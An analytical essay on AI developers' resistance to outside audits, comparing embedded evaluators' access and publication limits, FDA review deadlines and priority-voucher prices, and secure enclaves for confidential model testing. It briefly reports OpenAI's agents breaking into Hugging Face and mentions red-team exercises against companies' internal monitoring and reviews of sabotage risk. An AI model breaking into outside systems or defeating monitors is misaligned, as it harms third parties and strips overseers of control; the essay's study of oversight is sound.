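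The case for protecting companies from antitrust law is that they otherwise cannot bargain over release dates and will keep racing for fear of one another. But a few market leaders could use a safety pact to keep prices up and hold back smaller rivals. A government that wants a slower pace could impose one itself, without an agreement between companies. Companies can also use antitrust law as an excuse by offering a joint slowdown that they know they cannot legally arrange.

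Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company over a longer period, avoid this problem because each company can admit them without making an agreement with a competitor. That may be one reason the calls for a slowdown began with evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes them as a good first step whose impact depends on access, resources and influence over decisions.

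A slowdown that restricted a company's own use of its models would also be more disruptive than it would have been a year ago. OpenAI calculated that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for each workday of human labour. Its median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents.

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted their strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic told Axios that it too might slow down or hold models back. OpenAI was talking about safety requirements in general and did not object to outside auditors. It had already accepted some delay when it paused part of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

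### What evaluators may publish

Secrecy is clearest in the rules about what evaluators may tell the public. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not judge METR's conclusions. METR thinks such a review is reasonable, but it asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The legal staff's involvement fits a concern about secrets, but the communications staff's involvement suggests that OpenAI also cared how the post would look.

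The passages companies removed from METR's earlier reports mostly look like ordinary trade secrets. Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts to its GPT-5 evaluation: details of a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report sent to OpenAI. None of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read five passages withheld from the public. Anthropic labelled four of them intellectual property and one a matter of public safety.

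METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the companies less control over the public report, which they had no right to approve, but they kept control over their own information. METR let each company redact or anonymise non-public facts about itself, and noted a redaction publicly only when it judged the cut highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some colourful details that supported the main claims were cut without a note. A company could also leave the pilot silently at any time before it approved the use of its information.

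These terms protected the companies' reputations as well as their secrets. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not important to its assessment, explaining that it depends on good working relationships with the companies. A developer can therefore influence an evaluator beyond the written terms, even when no launch is near and no trade secret is at stake.

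A dispute over Anthropic's pace of research is the clearest example of what redaction can hide. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

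A rival can use a developer's headcount, computing power and rate of progress to judge how far behind it is. Secrecy is therefore partly a product of the race, since a developer without close competitors would have much less reason to hide this information. But Brinsa also compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible.

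METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Knowing that the figure was 1.97 rather than just "less than two" would help a rival little, but it would give the public a better idea of how close the company was to a point that worries many researchers. Whatever its purpose, the wording made the company look safer.

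Developers have some reason to fear that evaluators will leak information by accident, because an evaluator that holds the internal records of several leading developers is an attractive target for attackers. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

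### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved contact with outsiders. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust, but it gave no more detail about what they had done. It denied that the firings were about safety or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts.

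The researchers give a different account. Korbak reported being told that the reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

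Both accounts are about information, and neither includes a launch delayed by an evaluator. If OpenAI's account is right, the company guards its secrets so strictly that it lost three specialists over them. If the researchers are right, OpenAI was protecting its reputation or its freedom of action and used the rules on sensitive information as justification. Either way, a wish to avoid delay does not seem to explain what happened.

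The dismissals may also affect later audits, because employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with METR will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, even when the company allows the conversation. The three researchers feared this effect, and wrote that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement inside OpenAI.

### Evaluators inside the companies

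Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff had begun working in its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that information and then publish their reasoning about the risks.

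OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using checkpoints and monitoring records from the run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The other two organisations are Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave.

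| Evaluator | What it can see | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people, no end date announced | Internal tools and information, with access like an employee's | Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | OpenAI may ask for redaction of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
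| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, with raw reasoning and selected safety tests | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI has also reserved some control over when findings appear. Its September principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*), and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods. Security researchers similarly give software makers time to repair a flaw before describing it publicly. A developer in a race can easily accept this practice because it delays the findings without delaying the product.

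Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The November terms are much narrower, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and any request for more access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work.

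Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. It also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a log that proved it before publishing the claim. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could still report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

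The evaluators have kept some protections. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

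### Does access without delay settle the question?

If time were the only obstacle, a developer would accept even very deep access when it held up no launch. The embedded programmes cause almost no delay, although hosting evaluators still takes up staff time. Transluce's published terms give it no power to delay a release, and Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke.

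Anthropic's conduct fits the time explanation fairly well. It gave METR broad access without a deadline and gave up its veto over the conclusions, even though the team would see compute and training information that Anthropic considers commercially sensitive. OpenAI's conduct fits less well, because it limited which models, records and employees the evaluators could reach even with no launch at stake. Those limits suggest secrecy, or fear of what evaluators might find. But the two companies have much the same kinds of secrets to protect, so something particular to each, perhaps its trust in the evaluators, must explain part of the difference.

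In the same months, the Hugging Face break-in also made outside scrutiny more valuable to the companies, which needed to reassure the public and, in OpenAI's case, to answer critics. Under the decision rule, that would have made a developer more willing to accept an audit even if it feared delay and disclosure as much as before. The companies also chose their evaluators, and a developer gives up less by admitting people it already trusts. Gyges doubts that METR is independent of Anthropic, and cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

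METR's access has also moved away from launches. It lists only two pre-deployment evaluations among its 2026 publications, of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, alongside four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two three-week exercises in which testers tried to defeat the internal monitoring at Anthropic and at OpenAI. Evaluators wanted this shift as much as developers did. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model is not enough, because many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

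Anthropic let METR's staff read the evidence but required redactions that kept most of the best of it out of the public report. It evidently trusted the evaluators to keep its secrets but was unwilling to reveal them to every reader of a public report, including its rivals. A developer can therefore fear publication even if it doesn't fear the evaluator, a distinction that the simple contrast between time and secrecy leaves out.

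### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that developers do not always rush to market. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it would not make the model generally available because of its hacking ability. It gave access to about a dozen named partners and some 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said its scaling policy had not required it to withhold the model.

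Anthropic delayed wider release of the model because it judged the danger serious, as OpenAI later did with GPT-6 Astra. The safeguarded version, Fable 5, came out 63 days after the announcement. A company that cared only about launching first would have sold the model to everyone. No outside auditor took part in the decision, so neither fear of exposure nor pressure from a regulator explains the delay.

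The delay probably hurt Anthropic less than a 63-day audit would have hurt a typical developer. The company could keep using the model in its own research, so it did not fall behind. Some of the partners were also its customers. It gained a reputation for caution, and a well-known model that few people can use is good advertising. Most importantly, Anthropic decided when the delay would end, and could have cut it short if a rival had released something similar.

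Withholding the model from the public also protected secrets, because a rival can collect a public model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Around 50 known organisations were much easier to watch than the general public, and only the few that develop AI themselves had much reason to build a competitor from the model's answers.

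## What drug regulation shows about the price of delay

When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, it gave up time and protected secrets, so it is hard to tell how much it valued either. Drug approval in the United States separates the two better. A company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new medicine there. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) describes applications of up to 100,000 pages, which include the drug's chemical formulation, its manufacturing methods and all the trial results. Since 1938, federal law has forbidden officials to reveal the trade secrets they learn from these applications.

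Drug companies spend heavily to shorten regulatory review, even though the reviewer is legally required to keep their secrets. They would have little reason to do so if the main drawback of outside review were the risk of exposing those secrets.

### Fees and target dates

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA was too slow with the drugs it did approve (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a response to this complaint, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA commits itself to target times. The FDA expected the law to cut approval times from 20 months to 12. By 1996 they had fallen to 15, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under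 Deadlines Set by Congress* reports a larger fall, from an average of 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, so the two sources probably count different things.

In fiscal year 2027, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit an application that needs clinical data, half as much for one that does not, and $416,857 a year for each approved product, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. To stop the fees from replacing public money, the FDA may collect them only if Congress keeps its own funding above a set level, according to the American Action Forum. Every five years the FDA renegotiates the targets with the industry, and Congress renews the law. The head of the main drug companies' association praised the proposed deal for 2028 to 2032 for "reducing unnecessary review delays", RAPS reports. That praise does not mention secrecy, but companies have less reason to bargain over something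 the law already settles.

The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets out the current targets. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. Priority review is for drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments or that treat a condition with no satisfactory therapy. The clock starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so a company waits about 12 months for a standard review and eight for a priority review. If the company submits major new material during the review, such as another safety study, the FDA may extend the date by three months, but only once per review round.

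The FDA can act on an application without approving it. According to its *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency approved in the first round 76% of the priority applications filed in fiscal 2024 and 68% of the standard ones. The other companies had to answer the FDA's objections and apply again, which starts another review period of two or six months.

If the FDA misses its target date for a drug, the company has to keep waiting. No law requires the agency to meet the date, and the drug does not automatically go on sale. Missing target dates could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay for its staff, according to Carpenter and colleagues. But an overdue drug can no longer help the FDA meet its yearly goal, so the agency has much less reason to hurry with it. A company whose drug just misses the date may therefore wait much longer. The FDA met all ten of its review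 goals for applications from fiscal 2024 and, on preliminary figures, eight of ten for 2025.

### What a priority review voucher costs

Congress also created a way to buy a faster review. When the FDA approves a company's drug for a tropical disease, a rare childhood disease, or a threat such as a biological attack, it gives the company a priority review voucher (Federal Register, 2025). The company can sell the voucher or use it on a later application for a different drug that would otherwise get a standard review. Buyers can resell it any number of times until someone uses it. Whoever uses it pays the FDA an extra fee, and the agency's target for completing the review falls from ten months to six. The drug must still meet the usual standard for approval.

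The FDA receives the same application and must keep it equally confidential with or without the voucher, so the buyer pays only for time. Dividing the voucher's price by the four months saved gives a rough monthly cost of delay.

Early vouchers sold cheaply. BioMarin received $67.5 million in 2014, and later that year Gilead paid Knight Therapeutics almost twice as much, then a record, according to RAPS. Prices peaked in 2015, when AbbVie paid $350 million, then fell for years. They have lately recovered, and BioSpace called Jazz's price the highest in almost a decade. Other recent sellers include Abeona, in June 2025 (Lowenstein Sandler), Bavarian Nordic (Barrie, 2025, *Bavarian Nordic nets $160m from priority review voucher sale*), Fortress and Rocket (Fierce Pharma, *priority review voucher* page), and Denali (ChemDiv, 2026, *FDA Priority Review Voucher*).

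| Seller | Date | Price | Price per month saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMarin | 2014 | $67.5 million | $17 million |
| Knight Therapeutics | 2014 | $125 million | $31 million |
| United Therapeutics (to AbbVie) | 2015 | $350 million | $88 million |
| Abeona | June 2025 | $155 million | $39 million |
| Bavarian Nordic | June 2025 | $160 million | $40 million |
| Jazz | Disclosed January 2026 | $200 million | $50 million |
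| Fortress | February 2026 | $205 million | $51 million |
| Rocket | April 2026 | $180 million | $45 million |
| Denali | June 2026 | $195 million | $49 million |

In 2026, then, a month was worth about $45 million to $51 million, or roughly $1.5 million to $1.7 million a day. The daily figure is an observed value for the delay cost in the decision rule. A $200 million voucher costs about 43 times the review fee.

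The price of a voucher reflects what faster review is worth to the keenest buyers, not to the typical drug company. A company buys a voucher only if it expects to gain more than it pays, and most companies with a drug awaiting standard review do not buy one. Jonathan Ross Goodman, Knight's chief executive, expected demand from large companies that were behind in a race to market, or ahead and trying to keep a rival off the faster route. He was selling a voucher at the time, so he had reason to overstate demand.

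The supply of vouchers also affects their price. Lawyers suggested that the lapse of the scheme for children's diseases could raise the value of tropical-disease vouchers, according to Fierce Pharma's *Bavarian Nordic's $160M FDA speedy review voucher sale shows prices keep rising*. Jazz disclosed its $200 million sale before Congress renewed the scheme in February 2026, and Fierce Pharma described Rocket's price that April as a slight cooling. Part of the rise since 2025 may therefore reflect scarcity rather than a higher cost of delay.

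Dividing by four also assumes that the buyer will gain all four months, but the FDA may miss the target or refuse the drug. If a buyer of a $200 million voucher expects to gain three months on average, it is paying about $67 million per month.

Patents help explain why four months can be worth so much. An earlier launch brings a drug's sales forward but doesn't change the patent's expiry date, so the company gains four extra months of sales at the level the drug has reached by the end of its protected life, when it may sell far more than in its first year. RAPS reports on a study in which drugs that had earned children's-disease vouchers averaged $363 million in worldwide revenue in their first year and $850 million in their third. Four months would bring in $121 million at the first-year rate and $283 million at the third-year rate. These are revenues, not profits, and the extra money arrives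 years later. American law can also extend a patent to make up for some of the time spent in testing and review, which makes a faster review worth less.

Companies cannot buy the right to show the FDA less, so the voucher market does not put a price on disclosure. It shows that delay remains expensive after the law has addressed secrecy, but not whether delay or disclosure would cost a company more without that law.

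### The rush before a deadline

Target dates may also affect how well the FDA does its work. In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The FDA replied that it could not replicate the numbers, and one of its officials noted that most new drugs win approval on the target date or shortly ahead of it, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted some errors but said the FDA's own records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the corrected figures still supported the finding. The 88 drugs approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem such as a "black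 box" warning, the strongest a label can carry.

The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues covers a longer period and first measures the rush itself, using 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved from 1950 to 2008. Under the six-month target, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the chance had fallen nearly twelvefold. Approvals of standard drugs surged in the twelfth month under a 12-month target. After Congress shortened the target in 1997, the surge moved to the tenth month, so the target almost certainly caused it.

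Carpenter and colleagues then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. The analysis covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. The odds of a later black box warning were 3.27 times as high for the near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. If 5% of the other drugs later got the warning, for example, about 15% of the near-deadline drugs would have got it. Based on data on the FDA's advisory committees, Carpenter and colleagues suspected that an approaching deadline rushes the last stage of a review, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing risks.

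FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the 2012 study leaves out obvious confounding variables and uses data with several clear errors. In their corrected data, the link is "neither robust nor statistically significant". A later study by FDA staff, Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues' *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), used the agency's internal database. It covers 219 drugs submitted after November 1997 and on the market before the end of 2009, and also finds no association between review timing and later warnings or withdrawals.

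The FDA has an interest in defending its reviews, but it has the best records of its own deadlines. Its 2017 study included only 11 withdrawals and 30 new black box warnings. With so few events, one study can easily miss a real effect and another can find a very large one by chance, so the ratio of 6.92 for withdrawals deserves particular caution.

In a separate study published in *JAMA* in 2017, Downing, Shah and colleagues counted more kinds of event. katheride's *Hot Topics*, a post on a medical college's library site, reprints the abstract. Of 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 71 later had a withdrawal, a new black box warning or an FDA safety communication. Products approved near the deadline had 1.90 times the rate of these events (plausible range 1.19 to 3.05). Products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as those with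 longer reviews.

The result for short reviews points to another explanation for the original finding. Reviewers may finish the easy cases early and be left with the doubtful ones as the deadline approaches. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more problems even if nobody had rushed. This objection is weaker for standard drugs, because Carpenter and colleagues found hardly any approvals before the last month of the ten-month target. Their comparison group therefore consisted mostly of drugs approved after the deadline, when reviewers had had longer to resolve their doubts. The objection remains strong for priority drugs, which are approved early more often.

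In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues tested whether new drugs became riskier overall after 1992 and found no significant change in the rate of black box warnings. Deadlines may still have made some reviews worse while extra staff improved others, since the law that set the deadlines also paid for more reviewers. Staff numbers at the FDA's drug centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

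Cohen and colleagues study informal deadlines, which avoids the argument over the FDA's records. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in Asia. Official targets differ between these countries, so they cannot explain a common December rush. Drugs approved in these periods had more reports of serious harm, including deaths. These reports are an imperfect measure, since doctors and patients do not report every case and popular drugs attract more reports. Cohen and colleagues also could not measure how much patients gained from getting the drugs sooner.

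The rush to approve drugs before deadlines is well established. It probably also leads to more safety problems, but the size of that effect is uncertain and probably closer to Downing's ratio of 1.90 than to the larger ratios from 2012.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Drug companies kept paying for speed after the law protected their secrets, and AI developers probably would too. But secrets matter less to a drug company, because it also has patents. It can publish the formula of a new molecule and still stop rivals from selling it. An AI developer relies more on rivals not knowing its training methods, and it could hardly prove that a rival had copied one, since the copying would happen inside the rival's data centres. If an official leaked a method, the law could punish the official, but competitors would still know the method. So even with protection as strong as the FDA's,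 an AI developer would have more to fear from disclosure than a drug company does.

Drug reviewers also have the advantage of examining evidence that already exists. By the time a drug company applies, it has usually finished human trials that lasted five to ten years, and it has normally met the FDA at least two months earlier to agree on what a complete application will contain. AI evaluators have to run most of their tests during the access window, and sometimes have to invent them, as Apollo Research found with Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that waits a month may therefore get a much less certain answer than a drug company does, which reduces the benefit of waiting.

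A month is also a much larger share of an AI model's useful life than of a drug's. If a drug has 12 years of protected sales, a four-month delay takes up less than 3% of that time, whereas a month is about as long as the gap between OpenAI's recent releases. Simply scaling the voucher prices therefore can't show how much a delay would cost an AI developer. The developer loses a larger share of the model's useful life, but each model may be worth less than a successful drug, and many customers stay with the company when its next model replaces the last.

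Drug companies probably agreed to pay their regulator because they can't sell a drug without its approval. They could not avoid the wait, so they had good reason to fund reviewers who would shorten it. An AI developer that dislikes a voluntary audit can cut it short or skip it without penalty. If governments made AI review compulsory, developers might well offer to pay for faster reviews, as drug companies did in 1992.

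The FDA also applies the same review and the same targets to foreign companies that want American customers, such as Swiss and Japanese ones, whereas the American framework for AI leaves out Chinese developers of open models. Models of a race predict that companies will mind a shared delay much less than one that only they face, and the drug industry's support for renewing the fee system fits that prediction. A voucher is an exception because it speeds up the review of one company's drug but not its rivals' drugs. Its price is therefore a better guide to what a developer would pay to escape a review that applies only to it than to what a review of the whole industry would cost.

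The rush before deadlines could easily recur in AI, whether the deadline is set by law or by a planned launch. The FDA can relieve the pressure by extending the date when major new evidence arrives, or by refusing to approve the drug and asking for more evidence. An AI evaluator with eight days before a launch usually can't do either.

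## Whether confidential verification tools save time

American law protects the secrets in a drug application, yet drug companies still pay heavily for speed. AI developers have no such law, but researchers have built confidential verification tools that could provide some of the same protection. For a developer that mainly fears delay, these tools help only to the extent that they shorten the part of an audit that delays a launch.

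### The stages of an audit

An audit before launch has about six stages. The evaluator and the developer agree on a contract and security rules. The evaluator connects its test software to the model, elicits the model's capabilities and runs the tests, and then analyses the results. The developer checks the report for confidential material. If testing reveals a fault, the developer repairs it and the evaluator tests again. NAAIMES (2026), a network of governments that includes Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States, also arranges its guidance for outside evaluators as a sequence of steps.

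Published figures usually give only the total length of the access window. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks and tested it for three, which leaves about a week for everything else.

Setting up security can take far longer than the test itself if the two sides use a new system. The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, Google's system for running AI models on people's private data. Ten consultants did the work, and the two main phases ran from April to September 2025. That review covered a whole platform, so an audit of one model should need much less work. But a developer would probably want a similar one-time review before loading an unreleased model into a system it shared with outsiders.

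### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign statements that anyone can check against the manufacturer's published certificates. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it. The chip also signs a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software running inside. People elsewhere can compare this hash with the fingerprint of the program they expect, and send private data only if the two match.

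To run a private test on a private model, the developer and the evaluator each check the fingerprint and approve the code. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the encrypted prompts. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. The enclave keeps the weights hidden from the evaluator and the prompts hidden from the developer.

Approving the code is difficult because it can be a trade secret. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Each side can then trust code it cannot fully read, provided it also trusts the chip maker and the owner of the computer not to conspire.

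In most audits the evaluator reaches the model through an interface, and the weights never leave the developer's servers. The evaluator's prompts are then the secret at risk, because the developer could log them and train on them. Trask and colleagues cite evidence from Xu and colleagues (2024) that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. An enclave keeps the prompts hidden from the developer, but it does little for a developer that was never going to hand over its weights.

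Enclaves could matter more to developers when an evaluator wants to study a model's internal states or alter them during a test. This work requires the model's weights, which, according to Trask and colleagues, developers tend to share only with evaluators they have deep relationships with, such as their own employees. The British government's 2023 request for weights might have gone differently if the government could have offered an enclave. But an enclave cannot hide what an evaluator has to read to do its job. METR based its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol largely on reasoning traces and incident reports, and OpenAI could not have gotten METR's assessment of that material without letting METR see it.

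### Trials of private evaluation

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. The pilot used public stand-ins for the secrets, with GPT-2, a small old model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows from a set of biology questions in place of UK AISI's tests. A researcher wrote the test code against fabricated "mock" versions of both, and each organisation then reviewed and approved the code.

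With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent the rest deciding what to allow. Half an hour is short, but nobody on the call risked anything by approving the test. A security team would presumably take longer to approve the same steps for an unreleased model, and it would have to consult lawyers.

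In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that also links the test to the model customers later use. The developer may first compress its model inside an enclave, which certifies that the compressed version came from the original. A second enclave runs the auditor's code on the model and publishes the score with fingerprints of the model, the code and the test data. When a customer later sends a prompt, a third enclave loads a model only if its fingerprint matches that of the audited one.

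The prototype ran Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors without AI chips. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered exam questions, summaries and toxic chat. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for the same model on an AI chip. At that speed, 100,000 tokens of answers take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes. Compression also lowered the model's accuracy on the exam questions, from 58.9% on the chip to 51.4% in the enclave.

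Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of using an enclave at 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of an AI chip. Their prices suggest that these two factors multiply, since the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the chip $0.12, a ratio of about 48. Nearly all of the penalty comes from not using AI chips, and they expect that enclaves on such chips would reduce the overhead to about five times. Loading the model took no more than two minutes, so the delay came from running it.

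The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place in August 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and two evaluators tested it separately inside an enclave on a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on standards for AI audits, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had kept in reserve and that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context.

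Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights, but some of the protection fell short of the design. Google's engineers would have had to rewrite proprietary parts of the code that runs the model before AVERI could inspect them, and they judged this too big a job for the project. AVERI knowingly went ahead without that inspection. Google also owned the cloud where the enclave ran, and its services signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint. An enclave is supposed to free the evaluator from relying on the model's owner, but here Google filled several roles that an outsider would ideally hold.

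Trask and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is now the human coordination needed for legal agreements and code review, rather than computing. They do not say how many days either took. About two years passed between the pilot with stand-ins and the one with real secrets, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits Google's security, legal and engineering staff with serious work on the project. Much of this time and work was needed because the evaluation was the first of its kind. A second should go faster, but nobody has shown how much faster.

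Google's stated aim for the trial was to make test scores more believable, not to save time. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the trial to an exam whose questions the student has not seen. Google had already launched Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in 2025, so no release depended on the result. The trial shows that a developer will accept outside testing when its weights are safe and no launch is waiting. Because neither secrecy nor time was an obstacle, the trial cannot show which of them explains developers' resistance.

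### How much enclaves slow a model

Enclaves on AI chips are much faster than the 2025 prototype, but measurements of the slowdown vary.

| Measurement | Hardware | Slowdown inside the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | Nvidia H100 | 4–8% less output per second |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) | Nvidia H100 | Customers wait about 21–30% longer |
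| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Nvidia B200, a newer chip | 1–3% with well-configured software, 30–40% with standard software |

Asad and Grunseid give the best account of why the results differ. An enclave barely affects the calculations, but it slows communication because the chip must encrypt everything it exchanges with the main processor and other chips. Each command from the processor to the chip takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a simplified test with about 181 commands for each step of output, sending them one at a time made a step 2.41 times as long. With all the commands bundled into one, the step was only 4% longer.

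Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in a low figure. Their low numbers also depend on software already adapted to enclaves, while an evaluator usually brings its own. They did not measure how long an enclave takes to start or to prove what it is running, and their largest tests used eight chips in one machine. Trask and colleagues expect that tests of the biggest models, with trillions of parameters, will need enclaves spread over many machines, which the Gemini trial did not attempt.

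Evaluators who train a model further to find out how dangerous it could become face a larger slowdown. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, training on eight chips was 10–13% slower because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data. Even this delay is small compared with the time people spend deciding what to train the model on.

### Proofs that a stated model gave an answer

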